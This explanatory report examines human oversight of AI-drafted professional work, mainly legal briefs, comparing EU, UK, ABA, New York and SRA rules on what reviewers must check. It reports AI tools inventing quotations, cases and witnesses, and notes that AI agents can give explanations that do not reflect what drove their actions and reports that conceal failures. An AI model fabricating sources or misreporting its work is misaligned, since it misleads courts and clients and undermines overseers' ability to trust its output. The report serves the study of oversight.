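# Human oversight of AI in practice: what a supervising professional must check and how much evidence they need

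## Human oversight, supervision and verification: the basic terms

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system's work and intervening to prevent harm. Laws, professional codes and company policies call for it in courts, hospitals, audit firms, software companies and public offices. The task usually falls to a supervising professional, the qualified person accountable for work produced with AI, such as a solicitor, auditor, doctor, engineer or official.

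A lawyer uses an AI tool to draft a brief, the written argument that a party files with a court. The brief cites 30 authorities, most of them earlier judgments, and quotes from many of them. The lawyer has to sign it. If a client later asks whether a human oversaw the AI's work and the firm says yes, the firm might mean that the lawyer read the brief through, that somebody looked up the 30 authorities, that the lawyer only signed the brief, or that a partner monitors the tool's performance across the whole firm. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own term.

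### Reading, checking and signing

Review is reading or inspecting an output before anyone uses it, whether or not the reader compares it with anything outside it. Verification is comparing a claim in the output with a reference source, which is a source or test that does not depend on the AI system. For a quotation in the brief, the reference source is the published judgment. Certification is a signature or statement by which a person takes responsibility for the output or declares that a review took place.

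A partner who reads the brief and tightens its argument has reviewed it. If she has not opened any of the judgments it cites, she has verified nothing and could miss an invented quotation, which can read as smoothly as a real one. A paralegal who finds all 30 citations in a legal database has verified that the authorities exist. If he has not read the argument, he cannot say whether each case supports the sentence that cites it.

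A professional can sign a document without doing either. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes a case in which two lawyers signed documents they had not read. Superiors had told a colleague on the same filing to make limited edits and not to do a "substantive review". The judge called the colleague's position "untenable", but still held that everyone who signed had a duty to make a reasonable inquiry into the legal authorities before signing, and could not delegate that duty.

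*Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, which a federal judge in Louisiana decided in May 2026, involved all three acts, but in the wrong order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) recounts that a lawyer generated a brief with the AI system Claude, and a human law clerk checked the draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer pointed the errors out to Claude, asked for corrections and filed the new version without reading it. The clerk had checked only the earlier draft, and the new one contained more fabrications. Verification applies only to the version that was checked, so somebody has to verify a passage again whenever the tool rewrites it. The judge imposed a $1,000 sanction, and the lawyer undertook to have "a human with a law degree" check every citation and quotation before filing.

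Checking a quotation from a case with another language model does not verify it, because the reference source is the judgment. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that he then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabrications, according to the law library of the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), and opposing counsel did not notice either. A tool that fetches the judgment and sets it beside the brief is different, because the text is then compared with the judgment itself. In the passage that the Daily Journal quotes, the court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", rightly listing reading and verifying separately.

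Oversight concerns the AI tool as well as the document. A partner who is responsible for tracking the tool's mistakes across the firm and can withdraw it oversees the tool, even if he doesn't see this brief before filing or sign it. Court staff who look up the 30 citations verify the brief, but they don't oversee the tool because nobody has put them in charge of it.

### Where the person stands

Organisations have people oversee AI systems in three main ways: a person approves every output, a person monitors and can intervene, or a person examines results in aggregate. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts such arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. In the first, usually called "human in the loop", nothing goes out without her approval, and Baum and Laux compare her to a gate. In the second, usually called "human on the loop", outputs go out by default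 but she can stop or change them, and they compare her to a switch.

For the brief, this is the difference between a tool that cannot file until the lawyer clicks and one that files at five o'clock unless she stops it. She might spend the same ten minutes reading in either case. But if she were stuck in a hearing all afternoon, only the second tool would file the brief.

A person who examines results in aggregate works after the outputs have taken effect. For example, someone at a law firm reviews last quarter's briefs, counts the bad citations, and changes the tool's settings or the firm's rules. This comes too late to stop a faulty brief from reaching the court. Baum and Laux classify reviews by whether the outputs have taken effect, not by how much time has passed. A weekly batch review therefore belongs with live monitoring if it happens before anything leaves the firm, because the reviewer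 can still stop a single item. They also recognise an oversight role for people who set limits in advance on what a system may do, provided they revisit those limits once they see how it behaves.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed a real case of after-the-fact examination. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, and their duties included giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors' feedback was incorporated into the assistant only once in that time, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it cannot show how common this problem is. But examining past results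 prevents nothing unless what the examiner finds can lead to a change in the system.

People also change arrangements as they get used to a tool. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that new users of its coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy with experience. The arrangement also affects which errors a person can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. For example, a partner who approves only the outline of a brief will not see a false quotation in the text. A person who sees every step may still miss the one that matters among hundreds.

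*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it; having a person present is not enough. Gaube and colleagues assess the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

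They separate the task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from the oversight layer, which they split into at least three layers. Their running example is a hospital tool that flags bleeding on head scans. The last column of the table below applies the same layers to the brief.

| Layer | In the hospital | For the brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient | The lawyer corrects or rejects the draft before filing |
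| Systemic | A system designer watches for falling accuracy over many cases and retrains the model | A partner counts bad citations across the firm's briefs and changes or withdraws the tool |
| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | A compliance officer checks that the firm's briefs meet the courts' rules and can suspend the tool |

Layers differ in what a person looks after, and arrangements differ in when that person can act. Approval and live monitoring both belong to the real-time layer, while most examination of aggregate results happens in the other two. The layers describe roles, so one radiologist can use the tool, override it, and report a pattern of errors to colleagues who can have it retrained. Adding people does not automatically help. When Gaube and colleagues analysed a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither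 of the two designated overseers would take responsibility.

### The person who clicks "approve"

Suppose the tool presents the 30 authorities one at a time, and the lawyer clicks "approve" on each without judging any of them. Is she an overseer?

Baum and Laux give two reasons why a person whose click is required for each output is not an overseer just because she clicks. The first is structural. Her click is a step in production, which makes her a component of the process, whereas an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it. The second concerns capacity. They define an overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared" for the role and in a position "to consciously monitor operations and intervene" so as to reduce the risks substantially.

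The structural reason cannot decide the case alone, because it applies equally to a lawyer who reads all 30 judgments before she clicks, whose approval is just as necessary. To resolve this, Baum and Laux allow one person to hold two roles. The brief cannot be filed without the lawyer's approval, but the tool can finish a draft without her, so she can stand outside the drafting and correct it. The careful lawyer performs both roles, while the button-presser only approves the filing. The second reason, preparation and conscious monitoring, therefore decides the case. Baum and Laux also think the double role is uncomfortable, because a person who is part of a process has less distance from it, and they suggest an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer to compensate.

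Ordinary usage, however, counts a human in the loop as a form of oversight, even when it works badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls it a common approach to human oversight while arguing that it often works badly. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists "human in the loop" among the traditional models of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight broadly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence it, and treats effectiveness as a separate question. It argues that an effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. On this account, the button-presser can count as an overseer, though a poor one, because she could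 strike out an authority but does not know which one to strike out and is not trying to find out.

The narrow usage is spreading mainly within one circle of researchers. Faas and colleagues adopt it, writing that a gate passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all", but Baum co-wrote that study and the Gaube framework, as well as the broader 2024 definition. A professional who reads "oversight" in a policy should assume the broad sense unless the policy defines it otherwise.

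The choice matters because, in the broad sense, a firm can truthfully report human oversight on the basis of 30 clicks. It is more exact to say that the lawyer had the task of oversight but did not perform it, and that her clicks amount to certification. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), saying that if an operator accepts an output primarily because an automated system made it, the decision is in effect automated.

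It is hard to tell from outside whether someone who approves an AI's actions is exercising judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that users approve without looking. When people do approve without judgement, it is not always their own fault. The EDPS describes Polish employment advisers who had authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but who had excessive workloads and too little training. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux warns against creating overseers who serve as scapegoats. He observes that an organisation can hand someone two sheets of instructions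 and tick a box, but would have to test the person afterwards to know whether the instructions work.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a lawyer may read an AI draft's confident account of a case, remember the case going the other way, and still let the draft stand. The lawyer is then using the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase that Sterz and colleagues quote.

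Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. A high rate of correct decisions does not by itself show appropriate reliance. If an AI cites 30 authorities, of which 27 are sound and three are invented, a lawyer who accepts them all is right 27 times without having distinguished the sound from the invented. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the way AI advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice.

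### How a tool differs from a junior colleague

Lawyers were signing briefs drafted by juniors long before AI. But a partner who signs a junior's brief without opening all 30 judgments it cites relies on things that an AI tool does not offer in the same form.

A supervising lawyer can ask a junior whether she read a case and where the passage is. The answer is evidence, because the junior remembers what she did and could lose her career by lying about it. Mitchell and colleagues report that some questions about an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself), such as why it changed its plan, can be unanswerable in practice. Agents can also produce explanations that do not reflect what drove their actions, and reports that conceal failures. The lawyer in *Brooks* pointed out the mistakes and asked for them to be corrected, which works with a decent junior.

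After two years, the partner also knows that this junior is careful with quotations and shaky on procedure, and she reads the junior's work with that in mind. A junior who gives the exact page of a judgment has probably opened the judgment. A language model can produce the page number without the judgment, yet users take fluent style and the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. The tool's record is also less stable than the junior's. Gaube and colleagues list changes in a model's performance over time among the main difficulties of oversight, and a supplier may replace the model, so two good years with an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

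Unlike an AI tool, a junior lawyer has professional duties of her own, as the case of the lawyer ordered to skip the substantive review shows. When a firm uses a tool, all the responsibility stays with the people who use it and sign the work. But a firm can test software in ways a junior would not accept. It can run the tool on two hundred old briefs whose authorities it has already verified, count the errors, and repeat the test after every update. Each count would apply only to that version of the tool and to briefs of that kind.

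## What the rules on human oversight say and what they leave open

The lawyer with the AI-drafted brief knows that she has to check it before she signs. To plan the work, she needs answers to five questions:

- Which items must she check: the citations, the quotations, the statements of fact, the argument itself?
- Against what source?
- How thoroughly? Finding a case in a database takes seconds, but reading it to see whether it supports a sentence may take an hour.
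- How many of the items, all 30 authorities or only some?
- What record must she keep?

An instruction to compare every quotation word for word with the published judgment and save a marked copy answers all five questions, while an instruction to review the output carefully answers none of them. Most of the main legal and professional texts on human oversight are closer to the second, though they leave different gaps.

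### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, deal with human oversight. Both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. Article 14 covers how the provider, the company that develops a system, designs it. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

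Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, summarises Articles 14 and 26 in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

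Articles 14 and 26 require an employer that uses a high-risk tool to score job applicants to appoint a trained manager who can overrule a score. They don't specify which scores the manager must examine, whether the manager must open the application behind a score, or how many applications to open. When a system identifies someone biometrically, Article 14 requires two people to verify the result, but it doesn't require verification in other situations. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs that a system generates automatically, but those logs record what the system did, and a manager could read an application closely without leaving any trace in them.

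The best-known criticism of these provisions comes from Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Laux found that the Act demands effective oversight but gives little guidance on how to achieve it, and does not specify what qualifications an overseer needs. He was analysing the Commission's proposal and the amendments under discussion before the final text was settled, but the abilities he called vague are largely the ones Article 14 now lists, so the criticism still applies. He also partly defended the Act. Because it covers every sector and there were no existing standards for effective oversight, he thought the guidance it gave "may well be as much as is currently possible". He expected technical standards to supply the practical detail, and in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on human oversight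 procedures.

Those standards are late. The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the delay in standards and guidance as one reason. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which may provide some of the missing answers before the duties apply.

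### Data protection law and "meaningful human involvement"

Data protection law addressed human oversight earlier. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might escape the article by having someone click to approve each decision. Laux describes this risk of rubber-stamping and quotes the EU's data protection authorities, who insisted in 2017 that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

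The United Kingdom has since put the idea into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added in 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation that takes a significant decision without such involvement must offer safeguards, including a chance to contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

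The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what counts as meaningful in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (the abbreviation stands for automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
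- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO is much more definite than the AI Act about how many decisions a person must look at. It wants the criteria applied every time, and it rejects occasional spot checks because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. It also wants a record of how the person was involved.

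The ICO's guidance is weaker on where the reviewer's evidence should come from. In one of its examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. But if the clock is faulty, the data the manager reviews will contain the same error. To catch it, the manager would need evidence that does not depend on the clock, such as the employee's own account or that of a colleague who saw her arrive.

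A companion page, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), comes closer to requiring such a source. It covers human intervention, the review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. The reviewer should have access to the original facts that the system used and should also consider any further evidence from the person affected. The employee could then show that she was at her desk, but only after the decision and only if she asks for a review.

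In August 2026 the guidance was still a draft, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account in relevant cases.

### The American rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation that publishes model rules of professional conduct, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in 2024. Under the Opinion, a lawyer needs a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the specific tool, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Take heed before using AI, according to new opinion*. For court filings, the Opinion lists items to review, including the analysis and the citations, and treats a missing controlling authority as an error to correct.

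The Opinion says that the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI means generative AI). The passage is quoted in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a study of New York's rules on legal AI by James Bryan Williams, who works at one of the state's appellate courts. The Opinion also allows a lawyer to check less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. It establishes that a risky task needs more checking than a safe one, but gives a lawyer no way to tell whether her brief needs twenty minutes or two days.

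New York's rule, Part 161 of the rules of its chief administrator, took effect on 1 June 2026. Under the state-wide policy in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), lawyers and parties may use AI if they meet their existing duties, and courts should not make them disclose it. The requirement to "carefully review" a filing appears only in the appendix, in a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore.

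Where a court adopts the rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing must review the filing carefully and "independently ensure" that the AI has not invented any cases, statutes or other content. Whoever signs the filing certifies that the review took place and that nothing invented remains, and the signature serves as the record of the review. The rule is fairly clear about what to check, and every item must be checked because a single invented case breaches it.

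The word "independently" is unclear because the model rule doesn't specify what the check must be independent of. The lawyer in *Noland*, who ran his brief through three more chatbots, might have thought that this was an independent check. A rule that required checking against the published judgment would have made clear that it wasn't. The model rule also focuses on whether material is invented. Someone who did only the check it describes might never open a real judgment and discover that the AI had cited it for something the judge never decided. A lawyer who files such a citation may still be in trouble, because her signature already certifies that the paper contains no frivolous legal argument or false statement of material fact.

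In California, the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* go further, requiring anyone who submits AI-generated material to review it for "accuracy and completeness". Completeness includes what the AI left out, such as a controlling case, but the rules do not specify how a reviewer should find omissions.

The advisory committee of New York's court system maintained that the proposed rule created no new duty, according to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*. Lawyers already had to review what they filed, and the rule applied that obligation to AI. The committee therefore had little reason to describe a new kind of check, which helps to explain why the rule is short.

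### How England's solicitors must supervise juniors and AI tools

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England and Wales gives firms detailed guidance on checking work done by people. The SRA's *Effective supervision*, which takes account of a Court of Appeal ruling from March 2026, advises on who should supervise, how many people one supervisor can manage, when to look at the work, and how much of it to check, including when a sample is enough. The supervisor should check more of the work when mistakes could seriously harm the client, when the work requires a lot of judgement, or when the junior is inexperienced.

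A check should cover the quality of the legal work, including whether it is accurate and meets the client's needs. It should also cover compliance with the firm's policies, ethical and regulatory issues, and file management. Firms should be able to show what arrangements they chose and why, and they should have evidence that supervision took place, such as emails, file notes and time records. They do not need to record every informal conversation about a draft.

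In one of the SRA's fictional case studies, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm advise buyers by filling in a template for leases from a particular housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they are supposed to read the leases as well. The partner in charge doesn't meaningfully check the advice, and the mistake continues for more than five years. The firm is fined £15,000. The case doesn't involve AI, but an AI tool can fail in the same way, by producing orderly advice that no longer matches the document it is about. To catch the mistake, a supervisor has to compare the advice with the lease.

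The same guidance has two short paragraphs on AI. The first tells firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work "looks like in practice" and to ensure that outputs receive "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". The second refers them to a webpage and requires an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility. The guidance therefore gives firms a method for deciding how much to check a trainee's draft, but leaves them to work out their own method for an AI draft of the same letter.

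A firm could apply some of the advice on supervising juniors to AI tools, because a bad letter would do the client the same harm whoever drafted it, and the amount of judgement involved is the same. Other parts are harder to apply. The SRA wants supervision always to include direct discussion between supervisor and junior, but an AI tool can't account for its work as a junior can. The SRA also lets a long record of good work justify lighter checking, but an AI tool's record may no longer apply after its next update.

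The regulator said more in August, two months after the guidance on supervision. That would have been a natural time to fill the gap.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, followed reports of invented cases in court documents and of confidential information in public chatbots. The regulator's general position is that "we do not prescribe exactly how those standards should be met", but the notice is quite specific about citations. Solicitors should be assured that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances the argument. These tests demand more than New York's check for fabrication, because a solicitor can't judge relevance from a database entry alone. The notice also cites a 2025 High Court judgment, *Ayinde*, in which the court reminded lawyers that they must verify everything in their legal submissions.

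The table sets the texts against the five questions.

| Text | Which items | Against what source | How thoroughly | How many | What record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only biometric matches | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | System logs, which need not show the review |
| ICO draft test | Significant decisions about people | The data behind the decision | Actively, with power to change the outcome | Every one | How the person was involved |
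| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | In court filings, analysis and citations | Not stated | In proportion to tool and task | Depends on tool and task | Not stated |
| New York model rule | Cases, statutes and other material | Not stated, but "independently" | "Carefully" | All | A signature |
| SRA on human staff | Legal work, policies, ethics, file management | Not stated in general | Accurate and meets the client's needs | More for risky work and inexperienced staff | Emails, file notes, time records |
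| SRA on AI | Cited cases | Not stated, but citations must be verifiable | Genuine, relevant and useful to the argument | All | A general duty to justify decisions |

The source column is the emptiest. Only the ICO's draft points to particular material, and that material may share the system's mistakes.

### Being able to intervene and having to verify

Some of these gaps exist because the texts impose different kinds of duty. Some duties are to verify particular outputs, while others are to be able to intervene, which depends on a person's authority, her training and the controls available to her. Article 14 is mainly about the ability to intervene. According to Bauer, it requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. New York's model rule is about verification and gives nobody any power over the AI tool.

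Checking an AI system's output and having the authority to overrule it are separate requirements, and a person can meet one without the other. A hiring manager may have full authority to overrule an applicant's score but never open an application. A paralegal may check all 30 citations in a brief and find that three are made up, but have no power to stop the partner from filing it.

The ICO found a situation very like the hiring manager's when it looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can see both the ratings and the candidates' answers. She has been trained to review everyone, but in practice she concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could have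 reversed any of them. Its test requires more than Article 14 does, because the reviewer must consider each decision as well as have the power to reverse it. It still requires less than verification, as the example of the clocking-in system shows.

How much each duty matters depends on the work. If a system acts continuously, as a trading system does, nobody can verify each action in time, so the power to stop it may be the main protection. A lawyer can always stop a brief by declining to sign it, but she can find out whether anything is wrong with it only by checking. For most professional documents, the professional already has the power to intervene without a rule that guarantees it.

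The ability to intervene is also hard to inspect. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that someone was assigned and trained, but that this is a poor proxy for whether the person can really overrule the system. Bauer, a compliance adviser, has a commercial interest in the subject and favours contracts in which the provider pays if oversight fails, but the point about inspection does not depend on that remedy.

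### The case for general wording

Regulators have reasons for leaving so much open. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tasks differ, so no single method of checking suits them all.
2. Tools change, so detailed rules soon go out of date.
3. Professionals have judgement and can work out what a task requires.
4. Fixed rules invite minimal compliance, because people do what is on the list and stop.

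Therefore rule-makers should set the standard and leave the method to the professional.

Different tasks clearly need different kinds of oversight. Laux gives an example from aviation, where some manufacturers let the flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, and others let the pilot override the system. If aircraft makers disagree about something so basic, a law that covers hiring, credit, education and the courts can hardly settle it in one article. But a regulator that deals with one profession, or a court that deals with one kind of document, can be more specific. The same two questions apply to every brief that cites a case, namely whether the case exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In practice, each level has tended to leave the detail to the next, down to the lawyer with the brief. The AI Act left it to standards that are late, and the SRA leaves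 it to firms.

Bar associations most openly cite changes in the tools as their reason for keeping guidance general. According to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*, the ABA anticipates in Opinion 512 that updated guidance will be necessary as the tools develop. Williams reports that the New York City Bar Association deliberately kept its guidance general for the same reason. Some rules do become outdated. New York's policy for its judges and court staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may invent citations, so the policy will need revising if the tools stop doing so.

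A rule about which source to check AI output against does not depend on the tool. The advice to open the published judgment, for example, was good before language models existed and will still be good after the next one comes out. Assessments of a tool's reliability do go out of date, and so does any permission to check less that is based on them. Rapid change in AI tools is therefore a reason for rules to be flexible about how much to check, but not to be vague about what to check against.

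If AI tools change too fast for a regulator to keep its rules current, they may also change too fast for a solicitor to keep her understanding of them current, which would weaken the premise about professional judgement. Williams argues that lawyers have no evidence about where a given tool fails on a given task, and that past experience is an unreliable guide because a model's performance can change even within a named version. New York's model rule also applies to people who represent themselves, who have no professional judgement to rely on.

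There is some direct evidence that organisations judge their own oversight too kindly. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with on automated recruitment believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. These were recruiters, who may be less careful than a solicitor whose licence is at stake, and the ICO gives no figure for "most". Still, the employers were free to apply a general standard themselves, and they generally concluded that they met it. Stakeholders at the ICO's roundtable discussed the need for clearer guidance on what counts as meaningful, which would be surprising if professionals preferred to rely on their own judgement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

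Specific rules can encourage minimal compliance. Under a rule against fictitious cases, a busy lawyer may confirm that all 30 cases in a brief exist and file it without reading any of them. But general wording sets an even lower minimum, because a lawyer who skims the brief can say she reviewed it carefully, and nobody can point to a step she missed.

Rules can also set a fixed minimum without replacing a general duty. The SRA is reluctant to prescribe, but it requires a firm to have its regulated work supervised by someone with at least three years' experience as a lawyer. Its guidance also suggests that the rules for legal aid contracts, which require face-to-face supervision at least once a month, could be a model for private work. A firm that meets monthly must still supervise effectively between meetings.

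More detailed rules would not prevent every failure. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams faults the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and the task needed. That may be right, but a lawyer who ignores an instruction to verify might also ignore a more detailed one. Detail is more likely to help a lawyer who means to comply but has to guess how.

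The argument for general wording therefore holds for only some of the five questions. How thoroughly to check and how many items to check depend on the task and the tool's error rate, so a rule-maker without good data on errors has reason to be cautious about fixing either. But which items to check and what source to check them against depend mostly on the kind of document. A court could specify both for briefs today in one sentence. So could a law firm, since nothing in these texts prevents it from requiring its lawyers to open the published judgment for every authority they cite.

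## What a reviewer has to check: the kinds of error in AI output

Opening the published judgment for all 30 authorities would tell the lawyer a good deal about her brief, but not everything she needs to know before she signs it. "Check the output" covers at least seven questions:

- Does each authority exist?
- Does the brief quote it correctly?
- Does it support the sentence that cites it?
- Is it still good law, or has a later judgment or statute displaced it?
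- Is the brief's reasoning sound?
- Are signs of authenticity, such as signatures, certificates and reference numbers, real?
- Is anything missing?

A reviewer uses the question about missing material to find errors of omission, where the output lacks something it should include, such as a controlling case (one that the court has to follow). She uses the other questions mainly to find errors of commission, where the output includes something wrong, such as an invented citation. She can check a quotation by looking it up, but when a case is missing, the output gives her nothing to look up.

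One document can contain several kinds of error. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Coomer v. Lindell*, in which a federal judge in Colorado identified nearly thirty defective citations in a single brief. The defects included invented cases, wrong quotations and misattributed holdings (what a court decided).

### Whether an authority exists and the brief quotes it correctly

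An American case citation has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), which gives the names of the parties, the volume and series of law reports, the page on which the case begins, the page the lawyer relies on, the court and the year. The lawyer has to confirm that all of these belong to the same case. The paper describes a Pennsylvania filing in which a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a case from a federal court in New York. A paralegal who typed in only the number would have found a real case and might have marked the citation as correct.

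The lawyer needs the text of the judgment to check a quotation. In another filing, a plaintiff quoted a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct and attributed it to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real US Supreme Court decision that doesn't contain the sentence. Searching the judgment for the quoted words would have revealed this quickly.

A brief also relies on facts, which a reviewer should not expect to check in a legal database. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a New Mexico defence lawyer, appealing against a client's murder conviction, filed a brief containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had invented. A reviewer has to check testimony against the trial record, because someone who only looked up the cases in that brief could have approved it.

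These checks are still necessary with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive versions of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. For the early GPT-3.5 models, around 25% of citations led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two bad ones. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to verify. These rates don't include real cases cited for claims they don't support.

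### Whether it supports the claim and is still good law

To find out whether a case supports a sentence, a reviewer has to read both. In a Pennsylvania defamation dispute, according to Liu and colleagues, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a plaintiff must prove about the defamatory words. The case is real, but the court stated no such rule in it. A database search would have confirmed only that the case exists, and there was no quotation to search for.

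Lawyers can also disagree about whether a case supports a point. When a second expert checked 40 of the false holdings Liu and colleagues prepared for their experiment, the two experts agreed on 95% of them and regarded the rest as borderline. So a reviewer needs a way to mark a citation as right, wrong or doubtful.

A lawyer can't tell from reading a judgment, however carefully, whether it is still good law, because the text doesn't change when a higher court overrules the case. The lawyer needs a citator, a service that lists later decisions and how they treated the case. Commercial databases provide one, but CourtListener, a large free database of American judgments, has no information about whether a case is still good law. Williams points out that an AI tool's answers can become outdated because the law has changed, even if the tool hasn't.

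The SRA's four tests for a cited case (genuine, relevant, verifiable and useful to the argument) cover some of these errors. To apply the last test, a solicitor has to read her own brief as well as the case. The tests don't include misquotation or later overruling, so a solicitor who relied on them alone could cite a genuine, relevant case that a higher court had since overruled.

### Whether the reasoning is sound

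An argument can fail even if every citation in it is correct. Suppose a brief accurately quotes a rule that a buyer must report defects within a reasonable time, then argues that the client did so because the seller lost nothing by the delay. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the law makes the seller's loss relevant to timing.

A lawyer can't use a database to check whether the AI's reasoning is sound, so she has to work through the steps herself. A firm could therefore divide the work, with a paralegal looking up citations and quotations and the lawyer checking whether the sources support the claims and whether the reasoning holds.

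### How well AI systems find citation errors

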